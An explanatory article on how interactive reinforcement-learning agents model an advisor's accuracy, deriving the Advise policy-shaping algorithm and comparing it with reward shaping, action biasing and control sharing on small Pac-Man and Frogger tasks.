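# Modelling Advisor Accuracy and Consistency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning

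## What does it mean to model an advisor's accuracy?

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task from two sources. Its environment returns rewards for its actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and an advisor, which may be a person or another program, comments on those actions or recommends what to do next. Good advice can save the agent a lot of trial and error, but advisors make mistakes, and the agent isn't told which advice is wrong. Modelling an advisor's accuracy means giving the agent an estimate of how often the advisor is right and, in more elaborate models, of where and why the advisor goes wrong.

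### Learning a small game from reward alone

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) tested its method on a simplified version of Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent controls Pac-Man, earning 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and losing 1 point every time step and 500 for meeting the ghost. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) later used Pac-Man too.

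A state describes the parts of the game at one moment that matter to the agent's choice: Pac-Man's square, the ghost's square and heading, and which pellets remain. There are at most 10,000 states (25 squares × 25 squares × 4 headings × 4 combinations of pellets), though walls rule some out. In each state the agent has four actions, one for each direction, and after each action it receives a reward, the points won or lost. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run, with later points counting for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

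The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well from then on. An agent with the true Q-values would only have to pick the highest one in each state. It begins without them, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm, builds them up from experience. After each action the agent applies a correction, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write as follows:

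Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

A short calculation shows how slow this can be. Suppose one pellet remains, two squares from Pac-Man, and the ghost is far away. The last move earns 10 + 500 − 1 = 509 points. With γ = 0.9, the move before it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 509, or about 457. Suppose also that every Q-value starts at zero and α is 0.05. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) used these values of γ and α for its Pac-Man agent. The first win raises the Q-value of the last move to about 25 and leaves that of the move before it near zero. After a second win along the same route, the earlier move's Q-value is about 1, while its true value is about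 457.

The agent must also find the winning route, which it does by exploring, or sometimes choosing actions that do not look best. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) include searching from scratch with rare and late rewards among the difficulties that human input can reduce.

### What an advisor adds

An advisor watching Pac-Man can give evaluative feedback or action advice. Evaluative feedback labels an action the agent has just taken, as when the advisor says "wrong" after Pac-Man steps left. Action advice recommends which action to take in the current state, as when the advisor says "go up" before Pac-Man moves. Terms vary between papers. Najar and Chetouani use "advice" for both and call the recommendation of a single action a "contextual instruction", and many authors write "trainer" or "teacher" for the advisor.

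Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that a person giving feedback has to judge the agent's behaviour accurately but need not be able to perform the task. Their longer survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), compares this person to a sports coach who cannot match the athlete. The advisor does not have to be human either. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, allow for another agent that already knows the task, and Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, include sensors. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) uses two open-weight language models as advisors, along with simulated advisors of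 fixed reliability.

Action advice carries more information than feedback. Correct advice tells the agent which move to make, while correct negative feedback only rules out one of Pac-Man's four moves. But bad advice can do harm before the agent has any evidence to check it against. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues use feedback for this reason, because a robot would follow incorrect advice the first time it received it, whereas it can compare feedback with the reward that followed the action.

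A designer must also decide which stage of the agent's learning a comment should change. Najar and Chetouani classify the options by this stage, and most stages can take either feedback or action advice. The example here uses feedback, where h = +1 means "right" and h = −1 means "wrong".

In reward shaping, the comment counts as extra points. The agent learns from r + βh, where β is a number the designer picks; with β = 10, a "right" is worth as much as a pellet. The Q-learning update carries those points back to earlier moves, just as it does the 500 points for a win, so a mistaken "right" also raises the value of the moves that lead to it and can change what the agent learns to do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the classical guarantee that a fixed shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it equals the discounted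 difference of a potential, a score attached to each state. Griffith and colleagues note that human labels break this condition when they sometimes contradict the optimal policy.

Value shaping adds the comment h to the Q-value instead, as Q(s, a) + βh. The agent then treats the comment as a judgement of that one action rather than as reward to accumulate, but the designer still has to choose β, which sets how much reward a comment is worth.

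Policy shaping, as Griffith and colleagues defined it, treats a "right" as evidence that the action is the best one in its state, rather than converting it into a reward. The agent uses all such evidence to calculate a probability for each action. These probabilities form the feedback policy, which the agent combines with the reward policy, the probabilities suggested by its own rewards. Their algorithm, Advise, does this with Bayes' rule and a single parameter for the advisor's accuracy. Najar and Chetouani define policy shaping more broadly, including methods that add βh to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action. They also list a simpler use of advice, decision biasing, in which the agent acts on a recommendation immediately and doesn't store it.

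The narrower sense matters for accuracy because how far a label should move the agent depends on the label's strength as evidence, which depends on how often the advisor is right. Someone could in principle count how often that is, but β does not represent such a frequency. Griffith and colleagues remark that the older methods' settings correspond only slightly to the advisor's accuracy, so a designer who knew the accuracy exactly would still have to tune the settings by hand.

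### Consistency and feedback likelihood

Griffith and colleagues describe an advisor by two probabilities. Consistency, C, is the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with the optimal policy, meaning the advisor says "right" for an optimal action and "wrong" for any other. Feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that the advisor gives any feedback after an action. With L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, a hundred actions yield about fifty pieces of feedback, of which about forty are correct and ten mistaken. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) applies the same two probabilities to recommendations and adds a separate quantity, "learner obedience", for how far the agent follows the advice. Liang and Cruz use the terms "frequency" for L and "accuracy" for C.

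Cederborg and colleagues interpret a C of 1 as a flawless teacher, 0.5 as a random one and 0 as a perfectly inverse one. Yamagata and colleagues observe that an advisor at 0 helps as much as one who is always right if the agent knows that every label is false, because it can reverse each one. This works because there are only two labels. With four moves to recommend, random guessing picks the best one a quarter of the time, and an agent that knows a recommendation is false still has three candidates left.

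C is a crude summary of an advisor's accuracy. It doesn't measure confidence, since an advisor can be confident and wrong. It also uses one number for two different errors, praising a bad move and condemning a good one, as if they were equally common. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors come from noise between what the person means and what the agent receives.

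C measures the advisor's agreement with the optimal policy, which the agent has not yet learned, so the agent cannot check the advice against that policy. Instead, it uses an assumed consistency, Ĉ, which may differ from the true value. To improve on this assumption, the agent needs evidence about the right action that does not come from the advisor, usually its own rewards.

### Repeatable and wrong

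In everyday speech, a consistent person gives the same answer every time. That quality is better called repeatability, and it has no necessary connection with C. In the arcade original, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a while after swallowing a special pellet, but the small board has no such pellets. An advisor who remembers the arcade rule might mistake the ghost for a prize. Whenever the ghost is next to Pac-Man, this advisor says "right" to a step into it and "wrong" to the step that escapes. The advisor is perfectly repeatable, because the same move in the same position always gets the same answer, but C is 0 for these moves because every answer is wrong.

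Some papers use "consistency" in its everyday sense rather than to mean C. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by how often the advisor has recommended the same action in the same state, and so refer to "consistent wrong advice". Liang and Cruz use it to mean agreement among stored pieces of advice from similar situations.

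The distinction matters in practice because two advisors can have the same C and differ completely in repeatability. For example, a careless advisor might have a one-in-five chance of error on every label, while a misinformed advisor is always right in four-fifths of the states and always wrong in the rest. Both have C = 0.8 if the agent visits all states equally often. If the agent collects three labels on the same action and follows the majority, the careless advisor's majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90, and more labels would raise this further. For the misinformed advisor, the probability stays at 0.8 however many labels the agent collects. Advise assumes that every advisor's errors are independent, like the careless advisor's. Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is an approximation, since a person who misjudges a move once may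 well misjudge it again.

### From one number to a motive

An agent that sets Ĉ too high learns the advisor's mistakes. An advisor who mistakes the ghost for a prize would send Pac-Man into it repeatedly, until the lost points outweighed the praise. Too much trust may also delay that correction, because an agent that follows the advice gains little experience of the alternatives. If Ĉ is too low, the agent wastes useful advice. At Ĉ = 0.5, the fifty labels in the earlier example have no effect, even though forty of them are correct. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues stress that a robot can hardly predict how often, or in what ways, its advisor will be wrong.

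Models of an advisor's accuracy differ in how much they assume about the advisor. In the simplest, the designer fixes a single value of C in advance. Cederborg and colleagues, for instance, set it to 0.7 for all their human teachers. Yamagata and colleagues instead propose that the agent estimate C while it learns, with a separate estimate for each advisor so that a poor advisor does not lower the estimate for a good one. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) similarly tracks the reliability of six language models as an agent consults them.

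A single number per advisor still can't show that a misinformed advisor's errors are concentrated in certain states. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe a teacher who does not understand the joint limits of a robot arm, and whose feedback is therefore sound in most positions but bad near the limits. A more detailed model estimates accuracy for each advisor in each state, and Scherf and colleagues apply that idea to recommendations. Such a model needs more data, because on the Pac-Man board it would have to estimate up to 10,000 separate numbers for one advisor, while a hundred moves at L = 0.5 supply only fifty labels. Yamagata and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, an estimate for each group of states.

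The models described so far treat errors as accidents, but an advisor may also mislead on purpose. A good record is then weak evidence that the advisor can be trusted, because a hostile advisor can give sound advice until bad advice serves its goals. At the highest level of modelling, the agent therefore has to estimate what the advisor wants. *Under the Influence* (2026) attempts this for language-model agents. Its "vigilance harness" extracts the action the advisor recommends, estimates the value of the resulting state with a separate model call, and uses these estimates to keep a running assessment of the advisor's intentions.

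## How does an agent turn unreliable "right" and "wrong" labels into a policy?

Advise uses a fixed value of C and a running count of the labels on each action. The derivation below assumes that the agent's value of C is correct.

### What one label is worth

Suppose Pac-Man has moved up several times from the same square, with the ghost and the pellets in the same places, and the advisor has said "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If up is optimal, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C. The labels together had probability C^u × (1 − C)^v, times the number of orders in which they could have come. If up is not optimal, these probabilities swap, so the labels together had probability C^v × (1 − C)^u, times the same number of orders.

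By Bayes' rule, the odds that up is optimal, after the evidence, equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. The ordering factor cancels, and what remains depends only on u − v, which Griffith and colleagues call Δ:

odds after = odds before × (C / (1 − C))^Δ

log-odds after = log-odds before + Δ × log(C / (1 − C))

Each "right" therefore adds log(C / (1 − C)) to the log-odds, and each "wrong" subtracts it. With C = 0.8, a "right" multiplies the odds by 4 and a "wrong" divides them by 4. With C = 0.55, the multiplier is 1.22, so about seven labels have the same effect as one from the better advisor. At C = 0.5, a label has no effect, because a random advisor is as likely to say "right" about a bad move as about a good one. Below 0.5, the logarithm is negative, so at C = 0.2 a "right" divides the odds by 4, as a "wrong" does at C = 0.8. At C = 1, a single label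 would carry infinite weight, which is why Griffith and colleagues require C to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Because Advise uses only the difference Δ, it treats two "right" labels the same as twelve "right" and ten "wrong". This is correct if the agent is certain that C = 0.8, but such an even split is a reason to doubt that value, and Advise has no way to revise it.

One reviewer of the 2013 paper objected that counting labels this way turns them into values. Griffith and colleagues said in their published reply that Δ affects the probability of taking an action but not the Q-values. Najar and Chetouani make the same distinction in their survey, where they group Advise with other Bayesian methods that treat feedback as a category rather than converting it into a number.

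### One best move or several

The log-odds rule gives how much each label changes the log-odds, but the agent also needs a starting value. Griffith and colleagues publish two formulas with different starting values.

The per-action formula considers each action separately and gives it an even chance of being optimal before any labels arrive:

P(a is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Any number of actions in a state may be optimal, and a label on one action has no bearing on the others.

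The one-best formula assumes that exactly one action in each state is optimal, or at least that the advisor has only one in mind. Praise for up then counts against the other three moves. Each action gets the weight

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

and the agent divides each weight by the total to get probabilities. After that division, every action's probability is proportional to (C / (1 − C))^Δ, so with no labels at all each of four moves has probability 1/4.

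If C = 0.8 and Δ = 2 for "up", and the other three moves have no labels, the one-best weights are in the ratio 16 to 1 to 1 to 1, so "up" gets a probability of 16/19, or 0.84. Under the per-action formula, "up" gets 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, and the other moves get 0.5 each. These four numbers add up to 2.44, so the agent has to divide each by the total to get a policy, which leaves "up" with a probability of only 0.39.

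| Labels so far (C = 0.8) | Up, per-action, before normalising | Up, per-action, after normalising | Up, one-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 2 for up, no others | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Δ = 10 for up, no others | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Δ = 2 for up, Δ = −1 for each other move | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Δ = 2 for up and for left | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The second row shows a limit of the per-action formula. An unlabelled move stays at 0.5 and a move labelled "right" cannot exceed 1, so "right" labels can at most double a move's weight relative to unlabelled alternatives, however often the advisor repeats them. "Wrong" labels can push a move's weight as close to zero as the evidence warrants, so an agent using this formula learns mostly from them.

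The one-best formula extracts more information from each label, but it works less well when several moves are equally good. If the advisor praises up four times and left twice, up gets a probability of 0.93 and left 0.06, though both may be optimal. Griffith and colleagues told their reviewers that labels on several good actions would still raise those actions above the bad ones, only more slowly, and that they expected a person to favour one good action far more often than the rest. In their experiments, they made sure each state had only one optimal action by taking 10 points off the reward for any extra ones.

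Later papers differ in which formula they use. Yamagata and colleagues use the one-best formula, as does a shorter 2013 paper by Griffith and colleagues. Cederborg and colleagues use the per-action formula with their human teachers, which suits people who approve of several good strategies. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the per-action formula as the decision policy of Advise, although the 2013 experiments used the one-best formula. A reader who implements Advise from the survey will get a more cautious agent than the original.

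### Combining labels with rewards

To combine the feedback policy with the reward policy, Griffith and colleagues multiply the two, action by action, and rescale the products so that they sum to 1. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) states the rule in full:

P(a) = P_reward(a) × P_feedback(a) / Σ [P_reward(b) × P_feedback(b)], summing over all actions b

Suppose that, based on its rewards so far, Pac-Man would go left with probability 0.70 and make each of the other moves with probability 0.10, and that the advisor has praised up twice. With the one-best formula, up has weight 0.10 × 16 = 1.6 against 0.70 for left, so up becomes the most likely move, with probability 0.64. With the per-action formula, the same praise raises the probability of up only to 0.17, and left remains the most likely move at 0.64.

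Another reviewer complained that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that each policy's probabilities already reflect how reliable its source is. When C is near 0.5, the feedback policy gives every action nearly the same probability, so multiplying by it barely changes the reward policy. This defence works if both policies represent their uncertainty accurately, but the reward policy often doesn't.

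Griffith and colleagues get their reward policy from Bayesian Q-learning, which Dearden, Friedman and Russell introduced in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998). Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state, while the Bayesian version stores a probability distribution over that number, which narrows as evidence accumulates. It assumes that the total discounted reward following an action has a normal distribution with unknown mean and precision (the inverse of the variance), and it keeps four numbers that describe its beliefs about both. To find the reward policy, the agent repeatedly draws a random value from each action's distribution and counts how often each action has the highest value. If "up" is highest in 100 draws out of 1,000, the reward policy chooses "up" with probability 0.10.

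These probabilities are approximate and tend to be overconfident. Dearden and colleagues treat beliefs about different actions and states as independent, but acknowledge that this assumption "is likely to be violated", since the value of one move includes the value of the moves after it. Their simpler update, moment updating, also treats the agent's estimate of future reward as if it were observed reward. The distributions therefore narrow too fast, and the agent can settle on a poor strategy early. A more cautious update avoids this but requires numerical integration at every step. An overconfident reward policy can also outweigh the advisor's labels. If it gives left a probability of 0.97 and each other move 0.01, two "right" labels for up at C = 0.8 raise up's probability to only 0.14. Griffith and colleagues ran into the same overconfidence and added an exploration parameter, θ, which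 they tuned by hand for each game, to 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger, a road-crossing game. So although Advise has only one parameter, the product rule depends on others.

Cederborg and colleagues used a different reward policy, Boltzmann exploration, which makes an action's probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. It ignores how uncertain each Q-value is. At their T of 1.5, a 10-point gap in Q-value (the value of one pellet) makes the higher-valued move almost 800 times as likely as the other. Under the per-action formula, praise can at most double a move's weight, so in their agent it matters mainly early on, while the Q-values are still close.

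### When multiplying is right

For the claim that multiplication is the best way to combine the two policies, Griffith and colleagues cite a technical note on classifying stars and quasars. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, consider two models that estimate the probability of the same thing from different data. The correct combination is the product of the two estimates divided by the prior, the probability before either set of data, and rescaled:

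P(x | A, B) ∝ P(x | A) × P(x | B) / P(x)

With the one-best formula, the prior is the same for every action, so dividing by it changes nothing after rescaling, and the plain product is correct. The per-action formula fits less well because it estimates whether an action is good, starting from a prior of one half, whereas the reward policy from Bayesian Q-learning estimates which single action is best. Bailer-Jones and Smith require both models to rest on the same background assumptions. Multiplying the two estimates may still work as a rule of thumb, but Bayes' rule no longer guarantees the result.

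The formula also requires the two sources to be conditionally independent: once the best action is known, an error by one source must not change the probability that the other has erred. Bailer-Jones and Smith give the example of two students who sit different exams on a Monday morning after a late rugby match. If both are rugby fans, a bad grade for one makes a bad grade for the other more likely, even though the exams are different. Once the match is taken into account, one grade no longer helps predict the other.

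An advisor and a reward signal can also be wrong for the same reason. For example, a pellet might lie at the end of a corridor where the ghost usually traps Pac-Man. The agent's early rewards favour the step towards the pellet because the 10 points come immediately and the loss comes later. An advisor who sees the score go up may praise the step for the same reason. If the reward policy gives the step 0.70 and Δ is 2, the product is 0.97, even though both sources reflect the same 10 points.

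### Testing the assumptions

The derivation multiplies one factor per label, which is valid only if the advisor's errors are independent. Suppose the misinformed advisor from earlier, who is always wrong in a fifth of the states, says "right" five times about the same move. With four moves to choose from, the first label raises that move's probability from 0.25 to 0.57. The next four add no information, since this advisor would repeat the answer whether or not it was true, but Advise counts all five and raises the probability to 0.997.

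People may also change their answers on purpose. A reviewer gave the example of training a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Advise keeps every label, so it would take ten "wrong" labels to cancel ten early "right" ones for approaching. Griffith and colleagues answered that the labels guide exploration, and that the agent's own rewards should produce the proper behaviour once the feedback subsides.

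Using a single C for every state averages over differences that can reverse a label's meaning. If an advisor has C = 0.9 in 80% of states and 0.4 in the other 20%, the average is 0.8, and Advise multiplies the odds by 4 after every "right". In the first group of states it should multiply them by 9, so it underuses the label. In the second group a "right" is weak evidence against the move, so Advise should divide the odds by 1.5 instead.

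Advisors may also give mistaken praise and mistaken blame at different rates. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier findings that people give more positive than negative reward. Suppose an encouraging advisor says "right" to 95% of optimal moves and to half of the bad ones. A "right" from this person should multiply the odds that a move is optimal by only 1.9, while a "wrong" should divide them by 10. The difference Δ is then not enough, so the agent has to count the two kinds of label separately.

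Advise also applies each comment to the action just taken. Griffith and colleagues leave delayed comments to future work, and Cederborg and colleagues avoided the problem by having Pac-Man stand still after each move while the teacher judged it. In a live game, Advise would apply a late "right" for escaping the ghost to whatever Pac-Man did next. One reviewer suggested that an algorithm built to tolerate mistakes would handle some of these misplaced labels. It should if they are scattered, but if the advisor is always one step late at the same junction, the errors repeat and Advise counts them as independent evidence.

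The other assumptions seemed reasonable because the advisor was assumed to know the right answer and to err only when signalling it. A slipped finger on a button is equally likely in every state and doesn't repeat itself, but a false belief can produce the same error again and again. A label also may not describe optimality at all. Zhang and colleagues contrast Advise with COACH, an algorithm whose designers assume that people judge an action against the agent's current behaviour. A teacher would then praise a mediocre move while the agent is struggling and criticise the same move once the agent has improved, and Advise would add the two labels together and get zero.

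### Is any C other than 0.5 enough?

Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, any feedback likelihood above zero and any C other than 0.5 should let the agent choose the optimal policy with probability 1. The argument is sound under their assumptions. If C is above 0.5, the count Δ for an optimal action rises by 2C − 1 per label on average, while the count for any other action falls at the same rate. Chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of labels, so the optimal action's count eventually stays above the others.

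For the average lead to reach twice the size of a typical fluctuation, an action needs about 7 labels at C = 0.8 and about 400 at C = 0.55. The small Pac-Man board has up to 40,000 combinations of state and move, so giving each one 400 labels would take up to 16 million labels.

The agent must also know whether its advisor's true C is above or below 0.5. If C is above 0.5, any Ĉ above 0.5 leads to the right action in the limit, because the exact value affects only how fast the agent becomes confident. But if C is 0.3 and the agent assumes 0.7, more labels make it more certain of the wrong action. Ĉ must be on the same side of 0.5 as the true C in every state. An advisor with an average C of 0.8 who is always wrong about the ghost will never supply the labels that correct that mistake.

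The agent's rewards might still correct for wrong labels, but the product rule does not guarantee it. Suppose the advisor always praises one bad move and always criticises the best one. At Ĉ = 0.8, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the bad move by 4, and the rewards have to shift the odds back faster than the labels shift them. Otherwise, the agent stops trying the best move. Dearden and colleagues prove that Bayesian Q-learning with moment updating converges to the true Q-values provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which this agent would not do. Cederborg and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting all the labels before learning began. The label counts stayed fixed while the Q-values improved, and the agent always found an optimal policy eventually.

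### From a table to a neural network

Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state, which is useless if the agent never sees the same state twice. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so almost every label would apply to a new state and be no use in the next one. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace these counts with a neural network and call the result Deep Policy Shaping. The network takes a state as input and outputs an estimate y, for each action, of the probability that the action is optimal. As in the per-action formula, several actions may be optimal at once.

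C enters through the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With h = 1 for "right" and h = 0 for "wrong", the probability of a label given the network's estimate is

yC + (1 − y)(1 − C) if h = 1

y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C if h = 0

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With C = 0.75, a network that is sure an action is optimal and then receives a "wrong" has a loss of −log 0.25, or about 1.39. The usual loss for such a task, cross-entropy, would be infinite, so the network would have to bend its estimates to fit every mistaken label. At C = 0.5 the loss is the same for every y, and the network learns nothing from the labels.

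Wei and colleagues point out that the same noise model leads back to the Advise formula when states are discrete. But the trained network handles repeated labels differently. Suppose six of ten labels on one action are "right" and C is 0.75. Advise has Δ = 2 and gives the action a 0.90 probability of being optimal. With sixty of a hundred, that probability would be almost 1. The network's loss is smallest at y = 0.70 in both cases, because it treats the action's optimality as drawn again for each label. After many labels, its estimate is less extreme than Advise's, which gives it some protection against an advisor who repeats the same mistake.

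Two further measures limit the damage from bad labels. The network has several sets of outputs on a shared base, which tends to give better estimates of uncertainty where feedback is missing. The algorithm also confines y to a band around 0.5 that narrows at every step until the labels have no influence. In the experiments, the band halves about every 23,000 steps at the fastest setting and about every 230,000 at the slowest. Unlike a change in C, this narrowing follows a set schedule, so a perfect advisor loses influence as quickly as a poor one.

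Wei and colleagues multiplied the network's output by the policy of a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a separate neural network. They tested the combination on a simulated two-joint arm that was rewarded only when its tip was very close to a target. A simulated advisor gave labels for the first 10,000 steps, and the algorithm was given the true C. When every label was correct, total reward was 16% higher than for the DQN alone, averaged over 100 random choices of the other settings. With 75% correct labels, the gain was about 4% and not statistically significant, and with 60% the two were about equal. DQN-TAMER, which learns to predict the feedback as if it were a reward and has no parameter for accuracy, did significantly worse than the DQN alone at 60%. With 75% correct labels, the best of ten settings raised Deep Policy Shaping's gain to 15%, so some of the value of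 imperfect labels depended on tuning that would take a lot of a human advisor's time.

Other researchers have changed the form of the advice so that each piece applies to more states or actions. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) derives the feedback policy from advice in ordinary language, because one sentence can apply to many states. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) deals with continuous actions, where each correction defines a set of desirable actions. The algorithm samples actions from the current policy, scores each for its consistency with that set, and combines the scores with the policy to produce a training target. In a two-dimensional example, three updates on the same correction move most of the policy's probability into the desired set. The correction's influence therefore depends partly on how many times the algorithm trains on it,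 whereas Advise would count it once.

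## How much does learning suffer as advice gets worse?

The methods that came before Advise have no parameter for the advisor's accuracy. Their designers set by hand how many points a comment is worth and how long it applies, so comments from an advisor who is often wrong influence the agent as much as comments from one who is never wrong.

### Three methods with no parameter for accuracy

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested four ways of adding human feedback to ordinary reward. Griffith and colleagues rewrote three of them in a common form to compare them with Advise. They turned "right" into a reward r_h and "wrong" into −r_h, and stored these values in a table H[s, a]. A second table, B[s, a], records how much influence the feedback has. Its value rises by a constant b each time the advisor labels action a in state s and falls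 by a constant d at every other time step.

Reward shaping changes the reward from which the agent learns:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B[s, a] × H[s, a]

Action biasing leaves the reward alone and adds the same product only when the agent chooses, so that it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + B[s, a] × H[s, a]

In control sharing, the agent takes the action with the highest H with probability min(B[s, a], 1) and otherwise chooses as if it had no advisor, so it doesn't add the two sources together.

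Griffith and colleagues set b to 1, d to 0.001 and, in Pac-Man, r_h to 100. Suppose the advisor mistakenly approves a step towards the ghost. Under reward shaping, that step earns as much as ten pellets, and Q-learning passes part of the bonus back to the moves that lead there. Under action biasing, the 100 points affect the choice of action only in that state. The Q-values still reflect the ghost's penalty, and the agent stops making the move once its Q-value is more than 100 below the best alternative. Under control sharing, the probability of following the advice rises to 1 regardless of the Q-values. If Pac-Man returns 500 steps later and the advisor has not judged the move again, the probability is still one half.

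B also rises with the number of labels, whether or not they agree. Five "right" and five "wrong" labels on the same move raise B as much as ten "right" labels, whereas in Advise they would cancel out (Δ = 0). An advisor who comments constantly therefore gets a lot of influence, even if the comments are bad.

### How praise creates loops

Reward shaping can fail even when every label is correct. Suppose the advisor praises a step towards a pellet and stays silent when Pac-Man steps back. Pac-Man can then collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth. With a bonus of 100 points on every second move, a penalty of 1 point per move and γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth about 4,900 discounted points, while clearing the board earns 500.

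The potential-based rewards described earlier avoid this problem. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that such rewards sum to zero along any path that returns to its starting point, so stepping back loses whatever reward stepping forward gained. To achieve the same balance, a human advisor would have to penalise each step back as reliably as they rewarded the step forward, and either silence or a mistake would upset it. Griffith and colleagues ran into endless loops in Frogger whenever r_h was above 1, so they set it to 1, the same size as the penalty for each time step. Their Pac-Man agent also oscillated between neighbouring squares, but only until the ghost drove it away.

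Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. They gave the agent the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" and raised the Q-value of going up to match. The rule was sound, and the agent could learn the simplified game, with its enemies removed, without help. With the rule, however, it began climbing down ladders in order to climb them again. Q-learning values a move partly by the best Q-value in the state it leads to, so inflating the value of going up also raised the value of getting back onto the ladder.

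The same study compared the learned policies with a short list of near-optimal rules written by GPT-5. In the game without enemies, the policies satisfied all three rules with no advice, with the ladder advice alone and with reward shaping alone, but only two when the agent had both. Missing one rule is weak evidence of lasting damage. The loop is stronger evidence because it follows from how the method works.

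Knox and Stone had already concluded that feedback should influence the choice of action, not the learning of values. They tested four methods on two tasks, using models of feedback from human trainers. In mountain car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in cart pole, a cart must keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks. Reward shaping did worst, and on cart pole it made no significant difference even at its best setting. The fourth method, which adds feedback both to the choice and to the update of the Q-values, fell in between. The ranking held when they varied the weight on the feedback and compared each method's worst result and range of useful settings. But control sharing did much worse when Griffith and colleagues gave it noisy labels.

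### Advise against the older methods

Griffith and colleagues used the small Pac-Man board and a four-by-four Frogger board with two cars and two water hazards. A simulated advisor worked from a hand-made list of the best action in each state. Each learning curve averages 500 runs of 300 episodes. The scores below measure the gain over Bayesian Q-learning without advice, on a scale set by the highest total reward possible in the game. A score of 0 means no gain, and a negative score means a loss. The published table lists the L and C values for "reduced frequency" under "reduced consistency" and vice versa. The table here follows the paper's text and figure captions, which show which results belong to which case.

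| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
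| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

When feedback is rare but correct, every method gains less, but none does worse than it would without an advisor. When feedback is constant but barely better than chance, Advise performs about as well as it would without an advisor, while the other three methods lose heavily in Pac-Man. Control sharing loses the most because a label after every move keeps B high, so the agent follows the advice nearly all the time and what it has learned from reward hardly affects its moves. Reward shaping does no harm in Frogger, but with r_h at 1 it cannot help much either.

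With moderate feedback in Pac-Man, however, action biasing outperformed Advise, scoring 0.25 to Advise's 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that feedback was frequent enough there for action biasing's excessive influence to help push the agent towards the goal.

The comparison also favours Advise because it received the true C in every case, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect advisor. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have done better with poor feedback, and they tested this for action biasing with r_h at 0, 500 and 1,000. In Pac-Man, an r_h of 1,000 beat learning without advice when C was 0.8 but did far worse than it when C was 0.55, where the best value was 0. A designer who picks r_h is therefore guessing the advisor's accuracy, without being able to tell from the value of r_h what accuracy it assumes.

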